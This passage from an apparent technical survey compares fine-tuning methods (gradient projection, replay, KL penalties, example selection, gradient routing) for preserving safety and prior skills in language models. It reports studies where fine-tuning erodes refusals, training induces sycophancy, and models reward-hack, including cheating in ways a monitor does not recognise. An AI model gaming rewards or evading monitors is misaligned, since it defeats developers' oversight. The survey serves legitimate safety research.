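Let K be the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. After training for a short time t in the limit of very small steps, the weights have moved by approximately

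−tg + ½t²Kg

The first term has no component in the sensitive directions, but the second may have one. If it does, movement in those directions grows as t², and the loss of safety grows as the square of that movement, or t⁴.

A two-weight model shows the effect. Let the safety loss be 5w₂² and the fine-tuning loss be −w₁ − w₁w₂, with both weights starting at zero. The initial fine-tuning gradient is (−1, 0), so the first update doesn't change w₂, the only weight that affects the safety loss. But as w₁ grows, training starts to increase w₂ too. Early on, w₁ ≈ t and w₂ ≈ t²/2, where t is training time, so the safety loss is about 1.25t⁴ and doubling the training time multiplies it by about 16.

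The general proof has a gap. Its lower bound on lost safety subtracts a remainder of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small, so the bound can be negative in the early phase the law is meant to describe. The law holds when the safety loss is exactly quadratic, as in the example. An appendix drops the assumption of a perfectly safe starting model but instead assumes the quadratic lower bound directly, with the same kind of remainder.

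The theorem also describes ordinary fine-tuning, without projection. In the example, a method that removes the second weight's gradient at every step keeps that weight at zero. Projecting updates away from a fixed set of directions throughout training therefore protects against this kind of curvature, while a single check at the start does not. Continual projection fails only if the sensitive directions change or the method missed some of them.

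Springer and colleagues argue that these directions rotate during training, which would make a fixed projection outdated. But they tested no projection method, and GuardSpace succeeded with a projection computed only once, so fixed projections do not always fail.

Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. They estimated F from 100 safe responses and found that a few directions dominated it. Some of this concentration is automatic, because an estimate from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues.

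They then fine-tuned each model on seven datasets and measured how strongly the total weight change overlapped with the sensitive directions. Gemini-2.5-Flash rated harmfulness from 1 to 5. Llama scored 1.11 before fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning, it scored between 1.38 and 1.77 with three harmless datasets, 3.65 with bad medical advice and 4.51 with openly harmful data. The overlap separated most of the damaging datasets from the harmless ones.

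The measure failed to predict harm from 100 Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had selected because they weaken safety, and it did not clearly predict harm under LoRA. With LoRA, two harmless datasets left Llama's harmfulness at 1.10, which is evidence against the paper's claim that some loss of safety is unavoidable. Springer and colleagues did not test whether harm grows as t⁴. They also did not measure how curvature turns the gradient, because that would have required too much computation.

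### Collapse without conflicting examples

If conflicting gradients caused the loss of safety, training only on the least conflicting examples should prevent it. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients resembled a gradient from harmful data, and fine-tuned on the 100 least similar. They repeated the test with another method for finding unusual, conflicting examples. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, this share was 6.2% for the standard model and zero for the two versions with extra safety training.

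| Starting model | 100 random examples | Least conflict, by gradient similarity | Least conflict, by outlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 extra safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| About 10,000 extra safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Choosing examples that conflict less with safety reduced the damage in five of six cases, but safety still collapsed in all of them. This fits the idea that training can start without much conflict and still reach sensitive weights. It doesn't show that projection would fail, because selecting data is different from correcting every update. An example ranked low for conflict may still conflict slightly with safety, and the conflict may grow during training. SafeGrad recomputes its safety gradient at each step, so it could correct for that conflict as it changes.

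The updates in this experiment were also large. Full fine-tuning on 100 random examples cut Llama's MMLU score by about 14 to 16 points across the three versions, so the damage went well beyond refusals. Qwen2.5-7B lost only 3 to 5 points, but 64% to 72% of harmful requests still succeeded.

Guo and colleagues also measured the largest eigenvalue of F in each layer, which they call sharpness. The strongest direction held 49% of the measured total for safety and 27% for knowledge of science questions, so safety was more concentrated. This supports the first condition in the argument by Springer and colleagues, whose own measurements lack this comparison.

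However, safety training had reduced the model's sharpness on safety data about 100-fold in most layers. Fine-tuning then raised the sharpness of one matrix in the last layer 11.2-fold. These results suggest that a flat region becomes sharp during fine-tuning, so a projection based on the starting weights might protect the wrong layers.

This measurement may partly reflect the loss of refusals rather than its cause. Guo and colleagues computed the gradients on fixed refusal responses, and these gradients grow as the model becomes less confident in the refusal. This effect alone would not explain why sharpness kept falling in the middle layers.

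After the model lost refusals through fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on ten safety examples brought the success rate of harmful requests back to zero. Most of what the model needs in order to refuse therefore seems to survive the fine-tuning.

### Why new tasks find the sensitive directions

Updates for a new task routinely point along the few directions that matter most to an old task, which a random update in a model with millions of weights would almost never do. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that about 10% of a new task's update, by squared length, lay in the 0.06% of directions where the old loss curved most sharply.

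They write the damage to a fully trained old task as

½ × alignment × ‖Δ‖² × average curvature

Alignment is the curvature along the actual update divided by the average curvature along random directions. It was around 1,000 in the experiments, compared with 1 for a random update. A first-order estimate captured little of the forgetting and sometimes predicted improvement, while the second-order estimate matched the early rise in the old loss well.

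Peng and colleagues attribute this alignment to the weights that the tasks share. Similar data cannot fully explain it, because strong alignment also appeared when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences.

Suppose a layer has 100 hidden units, and later weights v combine them into one output for both tasks. Backpropagation sends every error to the hidden layer as a multiple of v, so the new task changes the hidden units along v, the direction to which the old output is most sensitive. A random change of the same length would on average have 1% of its squared length in that direction, so for the same inputs, the new task's update does 100 times as much second-order damage as the random change would.

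In deeper networks, the weight matrices before and after a layer shape both the new task's gradient and the curvature of the old task's loss. Training with weight decay tends to leave these matrices with only a few strong directions, which pushes the gradient and the curvature into the same small subspace. Peng and colleagues prove a version of this for networks without nonlinearities, at the first step of training on randomly rotated data. The effect appears only in networks with at least two layers.

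GPM and Adam-NSCL remove only part of this alignment, because they restrict only the input side of each layer's gradient. Adam-NSCL, for example, reduced it from about 1,000 to about 100. The error side, which comes from backpropagation, still contains the directions imposed by later layers. This matters most in the first layers, where the inputs have passed through few or no earlier weights and may have no small set of dominant directions.

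The remaining alignment does damage only because practical methods use an approximate null space. Peng and colleagues' correction, backGP, also removes the main directions of old gradients on the error side:

G′ = (I − NNᵀ) G (I − MMᵀ)

The columns of M span the main directions of the old inputs, and the columns of N span the main directions of the old gradients with respect to the layer's outputs. If each projection leaves 10% of a harmful component, applying both leaves 1%.

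The table compares Adam-NSCL with and without backGP. Both versions use a modern image network and a penalty that keeps the weight matrices from losing rank.

| Benchmark | Just after learning: without / with backGP | Final: without / with backGP |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 89.6% / 87.9% | 82.0% / 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 93.1% / 91.2% | 82.9% / 90.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 25 tasks | 77.5% / 74.1% | 68.8% / 73.2% |

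The stricter projection reduced new learning by 2 to 3 points and raised final accuracy by 4 to 7 points. The paper's headline accuracy gain of 12.7% includes the effect of the rank penalty. The gain it reports for backGP alone is 5.9%.

The second condition in Springer and colleagues' argument is that the fine-tuning gradient starts almost perpendicular to the sensitive directions, but Peng and colleagues measured strong alignment at the first step in image networks. If language models behave the same way, damage starts immediately and grows as t² instead of t⁴. Projection at each step would then be more useful than the fourth-power law suggests, because it can remove overlap that is already present.

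### When the optimizer changes the step

Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, so weights with small gradients still take sizeable steps.

Suppose the protected loss has gradient (1, 2) and projection leaves (2, −1), which is perpendicular to it. On its first step, Adam divides each entry by its absolute value, which gives (1, −1). The inner product of this update with the protected gradient is −1. To first order, a step with learning rate η therefore raises the protected loss by η, whereas a step along the projected gradient would have left it unchanged.

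Momentum, the running average of gradients, can raise the protected loss when the protected direction changes. *Hyperbolic Multimodal Continual Learning* (2026) points out that if the projection is fixed, the average stays in the allowed subspace because every gradient added to it is in that subspace. This is no longer guaranteed when a method recomputes the protected gradient. Suppose the average is (0, 1) and the protected gradient becomes (0.6, −0.8). A typical momentum setting keeps 90% of the old average, so the next step raises the protected loss by 0.72η even if the new gradient is perfectly projected.

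Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, and the projection does not apply to this pull. The effect can be tiny. With CORD's settings, weight decay shrinks each weight by one part in 100 million per step.

In *Towards Continual Learning*, Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the projection's protection Adam undoes. Their method, Subspace Tuning, protects the strongest 99% of each weight matrix's singular directions on both the input and output sides, leaving 0.01% of the matrix's dimensions free. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B for 60 steps on eight examples, which every version learned almost perfectly, then measured the loss on ordinary sentences.

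| What the method projects | Rise in loss on ordinary sentences | Share of weight change in protected directions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.0 | 98% |
| The gradient | 0.72 | 69% |
| The gradient and Adam's step | 3.28 | 0% |
| Adam's step only | 0.13 | 0% |

Projecting only the gradient, before Adam used it to compute the update, let most of the change return to the protected directions. Projecting the update Adam computed kept the change out of those directions and did the least damage to the protected objective.

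Projecting both the gradient and the step also kept every update in the allowed directions, but it did 25 times as much damage as projecting only the step. One likely reason is that Adam then receives only the small projected gradients and scales them up to full-sized steps. When Adam receives the whole gradient, the part of its step that remains after projection stays small. This would not explain why projecting only the gradient did less damage than projecting both.

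The same rescaling can undo methods such as SGP, which remove only part of a component. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning*, show that if a method removes a fraction α of the gradient along a direction, Adam eventually enlarges steps along it by about

1 / (1 − α)

Removing half the component therefore doubles the step size, which cancels the protection. The measured increase in that case was 2.14-fold. The formula is exact only when the direction corresponds to a single weight.

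The repair uses the projected gradient for Adam's momentum but the original gradient for its scaling. On a sequence of eight text domains, the forgetting score was 12.6 without protection, 11.0 when the projected gradient was used for both, and 9.1 with the repair. On a harder sequence with more overlap between domains, four existing projection methods scored 12.5 to 12.8, barely better than the 13.2 without protection.

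The repair alone worsened the score there to 14.1. The score reached 9.4 only when Hu and colleagues also weakened the projection as more of the gradient fell in the protected subspace, so Adam's scaling is only part of the problem. In their comparison, they also treat Adam-NSCL as projecting gradients before Adam, although the original method projects Adam's steps.

### Protected directions that go out of date

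Refreshing the protected directions does not always improve protection. In OGPSA, more frequent refreshing preserved factual accuracy better because each refresh measured the reference data again. By contrast, Subspace Tuning recomputes its directions from the current weights alone, so once training has changed those weights, a direction that mattered to the original model can lose its protection.

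Chavan and colleagues therefore treat refreshing the protected directions as a way to trade retention for learning. When they refreshed every ten steps, Qwen3-8B learned the new task as well as it did with ordinary fine-tuning, but it lost 3 to 5 more points of earlier ability than when they used the original directions throughout. Fixed directions limit learning but keep a stable reference to the original model, which refreshing replaces with the model's current state.

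### Orthogonal natural gradient descent

Some weight changes affect a model's predictions more than others. The natural gradient accounts for this by replacing the gradient g with F⁻¹g, which takes smaller steps in directions where predictions are sensitive. Yadav, Mendoza and Korrapati (2025) combined it with OGD in *ONG*, hoping to learn faster without more forgetting. Their method, orthogonal natural gradient descent, multiplies both the new gradients and the stored output gradients by F⁻¹, then applies OGD's ordinary projection.

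They trained a network on 15 tasks in sequence. Forgetting is the average drop from each task's best accuracy, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Forgetting: OGD / ONG | Final accuracy: OGD / ONG |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled digits | 4.2 / 58.7 | 82.7% / 32.5% |
| Rotated digits | 16.1 / 28.7 | 77.7% / 69.1% |

On the scrambled digits, ONG learned the last task better than OGD (96.4% accuracy against 93.4%), but its accuracy on the first task fell to 5.4%, compared with 38.9% for OGD. Storing output gradients from extra examples barely helped.

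Yadav and colleagues conclude that simply combining natural gradients with orthogonal projection doesn't work. A likely reason is that ONG makes the step Δ perpendicular to F⁻¹v, where v is the gradient of an old output, whereas preserving that output to first order requires v·Δ = 0. Suppose v = (1, 1) and F multiplies the first entry by 4 and leaves the second unchanged. ONG then stores (0.25, 1) and allows the update (1, −0.25). The inner product of this update with v is 0.75, so the old output changes even though the update is exactly perpendicular to the stored vector.

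Measuring right angles with F would fix this mismatch, because (F⁻¹v)ᵀFΔ = v·Δ. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Garg, Kolhe and colleagues, 2026) also uses F to define right angles, and reports strong results on digit and CIFAR benchmarks. In Hu and colleagues' tests, this method caused less forgetting than the other projection methods on the easier text sequence, with a score of 10.3. On the harder sequence, it was one of the four that did little better than no protection.

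## Methods that keep both objectives in training

Projection deletes the part of an update that opposes the protected objective. Other methods keep that part and limit the damage by training on both losses, penalizing changes in behaviour, choosing examples that conflict less, or confining harmful updates to weights that a developer can remove later.

Training on both losses is similar to projection, because a conflict-only projection step is also a weighted sum of the two gradients. In the two-weight example, the projected update (0, 0.8) equals b + 0.6a. Projection resets the weight on a at every step to the smallest value that keeps the protected loss from rising. With a fixed weight, the protected loss can rise if the other objective improves enough to offset it.

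For example, suppose a single weight w starts at 0, the old loss is ½w² and the new loss is ½(w − 2)². Training on the sum of the losses ends at w = 1, where each loss is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.01, conflict-only projection first moves w to 0.02, because the old gradient is zero at the start. Every further step towards 2 conflicts with the old task, so training stops there, with the new loss at 1.96.

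### Replay against A-GEM

Replay adds stored examples from old tasks to each training batch. In *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019) compared replay with A-GEM, which some of them had helped to develop. Both methods went through the new data once and could store the same number of old examples. The table gives average accuracy after 17 to 20 tasks. The memory kept the latest examples of each class, and the larger memory held 10 to 15 per class.

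| Benchmark | No protection | One example per class: A-GEM / replay | Larger memory: A-GEM / replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled digits | 53.5% | 62.1% / 70.2% | 66.0% / 79.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.6% | 54.9% / 56.2% | 63.1% / 64.3% |
| miniImageNet | 34.7% | 48.2% / 49.0% | 54.0% / 55.9% |
| Bird species | 55.7% | 62.1% / 65.0% | 62.5% / 75.5% |

Replay was clearly better on the digits and birds, while the gaps on the other two benchmarks were within the variation between runs. Replay was also faster than A-GEM. Training on CIFAR-100 took 116 seconds with replay, 230 with A-GEM and 87 without protection.

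The choice of stored examples also affected accuracy. With the larger memory, keeping a random sample of everything seen so far raised replay's accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 68.5%, about the same as joint training's 68.3%. With room for only one example per class, the random sample lost every example of some classes, and accuracy fell to 53.1%, slightly below A-GEM.

A-GEM uses stored examples only to correct conflicting updates, so it learns nothing from them when the gradients agree. Chaudhry and colleagues found that A-GEM never fitted its stored examples perfectly, whereas replay memorized them. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had expected this memorization to cause overfitting, and in a test with rotated digits, training only on ten stored examples cut accuracy on the old task from 85% to 40%. But training on those examples together with the new task's data always kept accuracy on the old task higher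 than training on the new data alone, because the new data limited the overfitting.

That benefit depends on the tasks being compatible. When the new digits were almost upside down, so that a 2 could look like a 5, accuracy on the old task ended at 30%. Training on the ten examples alone gave higher accuracy.

Replay, like projection, can weaken the new objective. In the OGPSA experiments, mixing general examples into safety training eliminated much of the safety gain.

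### Replay combined with projection

Replay changes the loss and projection changes the path training takes, so a developer could use both. Hess and colleagues tried this because networks often show a stability gap, where accuracy on old tasks drops sharply at the start of a new task and then recovers. They found this drop even when the network trained on all the old data, so better replay alone cannot remove it. A likely reason is that the old loss initially has almost no gradient, so the combined update follows the new task.

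The preregistered experiments applied the projection rules of A-GEM and GEM to the combined replay gradient. These are the final accuracies with several passes through the data, averaged over five seeds.

| Benchmark | Replay | Replay with A-GEM | Replay with GEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 91.9% | 91.8% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-100, same categories but new kinds of image | 48.6% | 48.6% | 23.9% |
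| CIFAR-100, new classes | 22.8% | 22.4% | 7.1% |
| miniImageNet, new classes | 16.9% | 16.9% | 4.7% |

Adding A-GEM made no significant difference. On task t, the replay update is (1/t)b + (1 − 1/t)a, where a is the gradient on the stored examples. Its inner product with a is negative only if

a·b < −(t − 1)‖a‖²

An ordinary conflict therefore does not trigger projection, and the conflict needed to trigger it grows with each task. In the single-pass version of the second benchmark, A-GEM projected no updates.

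GEM checks each old task separately, so it intervened more often. It slightly reduced the stability gap on the rotated digits, raising the average lowest accuracy during training from 83.1% to 84.1%, but performance collapsed on the photographs. Adding projection to replay is reasonable in principle, but these results give no general reason to do it.

### Weighted sums against gradient surgery

The simplest form of scalarization adds the losses, each with a weight of 1. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) compared this sum with PCGrad and other methods that modify or reweight each task's gradient. They tested supervised and reinforcement learning, and used the same standard regularization, such as dropout and early stopping, with the sum as with the other methods.

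No specialized method consistently beat training on the sum of the losses. For example, on images that each contain two digits, the confidence intervals of all the methods overlapped across ten runs. Kurin and colleagues argue that the specialized methods mainly reduce overfitting, which techniques that need less computation can also do. Xin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a concurrent review by tuning the weights of the sum.

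Summing the task losses takes less compute than PCGrad because it needs only one backward pass, regardless of the number of tasks. PCGrad's original advantage over ordinary joint training may have come partly from weak baselines.

Newer tests on language models are more favourable to projection. In Xiao and colleagues' unlearning experiments, projection preserved more general knowledge than adding the gradients did. Adding gradients with a fixed weight may work poorly in unlearning because gradient ascent speeds up as it succeeds. CORD also mostly beat plain addition, but the tests used only two mixing weights and one training seed. Neither result shows that projection beats a sum whose weight is tuned thoroughly or adjusted during training.

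### How a KL penalty protects behaviour

A KL penalty compares the whole output distribution of the model in training, p_θ, with that of the original model, p_ref:

loss = task loss + β · average KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref)

The average is taken over a set of prompts, and β sets the penalty's strength. For a small weight change Δ, the KL divergence is approximately ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher matrix of output sensitivities. The penalty's gradient is then βFΔ, which grows as the weights move along any direction that changes the outputs.

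A KL penalty can protect behaviour that a few reference gradients miss. Suppose the outputs have sensitivity 4 to the first weight, 1 to the second and 0 to the third, and the new task pushes all three upward with a constant gradient of size 1. With a penalty coefficient of β = 1, the first weight stops at 0.25 and the second at 1, while the third moves freely. Projection against a reference gradient of (1, 0, 0) would freeze the first weight but let the second grow without limit.

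The KL penalty also uses more information from each prompt than ordinary training on a safe answer, which raises the probability of that one answer. The penalty keeps the probabilities of all possible next tokens close to their original values. However, it only measures behaviour on the chosen prompts, and it penalises useful changes as well as harmful ones.

### The selective generalization benchmark

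Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, tested a KL penalty and projection side by side in 2025. They wanted models to learn a task without picking up related bad behaviour elsewhere. In each experiment, the alignment data was less than a quarter the size of the task data and did not cover all the situations where the bad behaviour appeared. They compared seven methods:

- mixing the alignment data into training, sometimes with extra weight
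- a KL penalty on the alignment data
- a penalty on changes in the model's internal activations on that data
- projecting the task gradient at right angles to the alignment gradient
- Safe LoRA
- DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers, alongside the task
- O-LoRA, which learns the task and the alignment data in separate low-rank subspaces

The first experiment trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice while staying aligned on other topics. The alignment data was about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 100, and answers below 80 counted as misaligned because the original model never scored below that.

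Mixing in the alignment data slightly reduced general alignment. Giving it more weight improved alignment, but the model learned the medical task less well. Every method involved some trade-off of this kind. The KL penalty and DPO balanced the two goals best, and training longer with the KL penalty improved the balance. Azarbal and colleagues did not find the same advantage for projection here. Safe LoRA did worse than other methods, and O-LoRA did so poorly that they left it off the plots.

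Mixing may have failed because the answers in the alignment data did not come from Qwen itself. Training on them teaches the model to imitate another source, including any flaws in that source's answers. The KL penalty uses the same prompts and answers but penalises the model for departing from its original behaviour.

The second experiment trained Gemma-2-2b-it to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, a user proposed an answer, always a correct one, and asked for confirmation. Training improved the model's mathematics, including on related problems absent from the data. It also made the model sycophantic: it confirmed wrong answers even on problems it could solve. The sycophancy spread to other mathematics and, more weakly, to capital cities and medical advice. The alignment data consisted only of corrections to false claims about capital cities.

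Here, gradient projection had the best tradeoff between capability and alignment. The KL penalty and the activation penalty also looked promising. But the 95% confidence intervals were wide, even with six training seeds, so the ranking is uncertain.

Projection appears as a single point because Azarbal and colleagues found no obvious setting to vary, whereas varying the KL penalty's strength traces out a curve. This limits the comparison because developers could have made projection adjustable by removing only part of the component, as scaled projection does, and a different strength might have done better in the medical test. Having only one point also put projection at a disadvantage, since a method with many settings has more chances to produce a lucky result, but projection still came first in the sycophancy test.

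The projection rule also required a lot from a small dataset. It removed both aligned and opposing components of the gradient and added no alignment gradient to the update. Because the projection was applied before the optimizer step, an adaptive optimizer such as Adam could have restored some of the removed movement.

Every approach depended on the relevance of the alignment data. Only corrections about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on questions about them. In a simpler test, Azarbal and colleagues taught Gemma to assign colours to points by a rule that depended on a trigger word. They then reversed the colours for words about positive emotions, and accuracy on every other category fell to zero. Adding examples for one other word mostly protected that word alone. Adding examples for more words helped protect the rest of their category, but negative emotions were the hardest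 to protect because they are close in meaning to the changed category.

### Penalties and added data during fine-tuning

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, used a different KL penalty, computed on the fine-tuning data. It requires no alignment data, but it directly penalizes the changes that the user wants.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security. The table averages their results over the sets. Lower broad misalignment is better, and a high score on the narrow task means the model learned the training data's behaviour. Each result comes from a single run.

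| Method | Broad misalignment | Narrow task | Incoherent general answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty on the training data | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Penalty on activation changes | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| Steering towards an "evil" direction during training | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Instructing the model to be evil during training | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
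| Adding random harmless examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| Adding selected harmless examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

The KL penalty prevented most of the broad misalignment but also nearly halved learning on the narrow task. Adding selected examples avoided that reduction. Kaczér and colleagues chose the examples by looking for harmless answers that the aligned model predicted much better than deliberately misaligned models did. They left out refusals, which had made the trained models less coherent.

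The success of added data seems to contradict the selective generalization benchmark. The amount of data does not explain the difference, because 5% extra data here is about 270 examples, almost the same number as in the medical experiment. But the new examples covered a wider range of requests, and a more varied safety dataset also worked better for Azarbal and colleagues. The studies also measured misalignment differently, and Kaczér and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if it scored below 30.

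The KL penalty could also block harmless learning. In one test, the model had to simplify arithmetic expressions, and on three levels the symbols had swapped meanings. On those levels, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while training with the KL penalty stayed between 0% and 1%. The methods that added examples performed about as well as ordinary fine-tuning.

The size of the penalty doesn't fully explain this failure. Suppose the original model gives the new answer's next token a probability of 0.001. If both losses are averages per token, minimizing their weighted sum with the reported penalty weight of 0.1 still gives that token a probability of about 0.97. The penalty's scaling, or slow progress early in training, may have mattered more than the final trade-off between the two losses.

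On a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, accuracy was 44.6% with the KL penalty and 41.6% without it. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, the penalty lowered accuracy from 90.7% to 87.7%. Steering towards the evil direction lowered it much more, to 38.3% at the stronger setting, below the untrained model's 66.3%. Adding harmless examples did not lower accuracy.

### When a stronger KL penalty lowers accuracy

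A KL penalty can preserve the original model's mistakes along with its good behaviour. In reinforcement learning with reward r, the best policy under a KL penalty gives each response y the probability

p(y) ∝ p_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

If a faulty checker gives a correct answer and a wrong one the same reward, their relative odds stay the same as in the original model, so the penalty does not change the share of rewarded answers that are wrong.

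Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied this with a transformer of 101,706 parameters that learned to multiply single digits. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. When the wrong answers differed from problem to problem, training without a penalty mostly suppressed them. An answer accepted on one problem was wrong on all the others, and because the problems share weights, training on the others made the model less likely to give it.

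A strong penalty cancelled this benefit. When β was raised to 0.3, the share of rewarded answers that were wrong returned to its original level, and true accuracy fell from 0.978 to 0.821, averaged over ten seeds. The penalty also limits learning on hard problems. At β = 0.3, the best policy multiplies the odds of a rewarded answer by about 28, so a problem that starts with a 10% chance of reward can reach only 76%.

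When the same wrong answer earned reward on most problems, training could amplify it instead, and pulling the model back towards its original behaviour would help. Li and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty helps only when the original mix of rewarded answers is better than the one training would produce. They used a tiny model with planted errors, so their result shows that the risk exists but not how common it is.

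### Gradient regularization

Ackermann and colleagues do not use a fixed reference model. They argue that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks, where a small change in the response causes a large change in the reward. Their method favours flatter solutions by penalizing the squared length of the reward gradient. At each update, it computes the gradient, temporarily moves the weights a small distance along it, and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients shows how quickly the gradient changes, and the method uses it to move the weights away from steep regions.

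They tuned this method and a KL penalty separately for each model size. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the model's response to a reference response. It also shows the model's accuracy on school mathematics when another model graded the answers during training.

| Test and model | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred responses, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
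| Preferred responses, Qwen2.5-3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Another of their experiments suggests that a fixed reference can limit learning. When they periodically reset the KL penalty's reference to the current model, a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate on a summarization task rose from 62.2% to 78.1%, higher than with any fixed penalty strength they tried.

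Gradient regularization lengthened each model update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the whole training step became only about 1% longer. The method needs no data from the protected objective, but it protects true performance only if flat solutions are also correct. Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could favour a flat region where the reward is wrong. In Deng and colleagues' experiment with a mathematics loophole, gradient regularization delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it.

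### Choosing examples that conflict less

Projection changes gradients during training, but a developer could instead choose examples whose gradients need little correction. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation*, introduced a method of this kind, called OGS. It averages the gradients of 300 to 500 general examples to get a protected gradient a, and gives each candidate example with gradient g the score

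1 − |cos(g, a)|

A score of 1 means the gradients are perpendicular. To save computation, OGS calculates the gradients on a much smaller model from the same family. It then learns a policy for choosing groups of examples and replays some general data.

The scoring rule has the same weakness as full projection. It ignores the sign of the cosine, so it rejects examples that would improve general ability along with those that would harm it. A theorem in the same paper shows that, to first order, the best examples for general ability are those most aligned with a, which the rule rejects. Selection is also coarser than projection because it discards whole examples. An example with gradient (−0.6, 0.8) scores 0.4 against a = (1, 0), and rejecting it discards the harmless 0.8 component too.

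Zhang and colleagues trained models on medical, legal and financial data, using 10% of the examples for each selection method. The table gives average scores on the three domains and on three general tests.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B: domain / general | Qwen3-8B: domain / general |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 61.6 / 53.1 | 66.0 / 60.3 |
| Random 10% | 47.9 / 59.0 | 51.9 / 69.1 |
| 10% chosen by OGS | 57.9 / 62.0 | 62.1 / 72.1 |

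OGS did much better than random selection on both measures, but scored almost 4 points lower than full training on the domains. On Qwen, removing the preference for perpendicular examples lowered the domain score to 52.0, about the level of random selection, but hardly changed general ability. The preference therefore seems to help mainly by finding useful training examples.

Computing the gradients on the small model added about 8% to the compute, and using the full-sized model instead improved results by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. The main comparisons do not include projection, so they cannot show whether selection offers a better trade-off than projection.

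### Gradient routing

Gradient routing keeps the unwanted learning but stores it where a developer can delete it. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* introduces a version called GRAFT, which adds two sets of neurons to a frozen model. During reinforcement learning, a monitor flags some responses as reward hacking. Flagged responses update only one set, the "forget" neurons, while unflagged responses update both. After training, the developer removes the forget neurons.

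The monitor never changes the reward, so training does not favour hacks that escape detection. This mattered when Qwen3-8B learned an arithmetic game in which it could cheat in three ways, only one of which the monitor recognized. Penalizing flagged responses eliminated the recognized kind of cheating, but the model cheated in another way on about 26% of attempts. With GRAFT, it cheated on up to 38% of attempts before the forget neurons were removed and almost never afterwards. On a version of the game that ruled out cheating, the GRAFT model's success rate was about 16 percentage points above the starting model's, similar to the best alternatives.

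This result depended on routing. When every response updated both sets of neurons, removing one set left cheating at about 22%. The Adam optimizer would otherwise cancel the difference in gradient size between the two sets, so GRAFT uses the unrouted gradients to set Adam's scaling. This resembles Hu and colleagues' fix for projection.

A supervised test used other models' coding sessions, and half of the sessions contained reward hacking. The monitor's labels covered only 20% of the hacking sessions. After training on this data with GRAFT, Qwen3-32B did not hack on any of 99 new tasks, even when a prompt asked it to. With such a prompt, a model trained on perfectly filtered data hacked on about 30% of the tasks. Without one, models trained with most methods rarely hacked, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. The test used only one training seed.

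GRAFT can also lose useful learning, because ordinary responses update both sets of neurons and some of the skill may end up in the set the developer deletes. To reduce this loss, GRAFT also trains the retained neurons alone in a separate "anchor" environment that ideally offers no opportunity to cheat. Omitting this step made little difference in the arithmetic game, but in six simpler environments, task performance fell to nearly zero in two and below the starting model's in another. Routing can also fail if the model hacks so consistently that it never produces a legitimate solution to learn from, or if the forget neurons do not capture the hacks that the monitor misses.

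### Data, computation and failure modes

The methods differ most in what a developer must have before training starts.

| Method | Treatment of the opposing component | Data or tools needed | Extra computation | Main way it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Stored examples push back against it | Examples from the protected task | Larger batches; 33% more time on CIFAR-100 | The memory misses important cases, or the tasks are incompatible |
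| Weighted sum | A chosen weight sets the compromise | Data for every objective | One combined backward pass, plus runs to tune the weight | A poor weight sacrifices one objective |
| KL penalty on alignment data | Resistance grows as outputs change | Relevant prompts and the original model | Passes through the current and original models | It misses untested behaviour or preserves old mistakes |
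| KL penalty on training data | The penalty resists the new behaviour directly | The original model | One more forward pass | It can block unfamiliar tasks |
| Gradient regularization | Training avoids steep solutions | A reward, but no protected data | A second gradient; about 1% more time per step in one test | A flat solution can still be wrong |
| Example selection | Training omits conflicting examples | General examples and a small related model | About 8% in one test | It discards useful examples |
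| Gradient routing | Removable neurons store it | A monitor and usually a clean training environment | Extra neurons and training in the second environment | Removing the neurons also removes useful skills |
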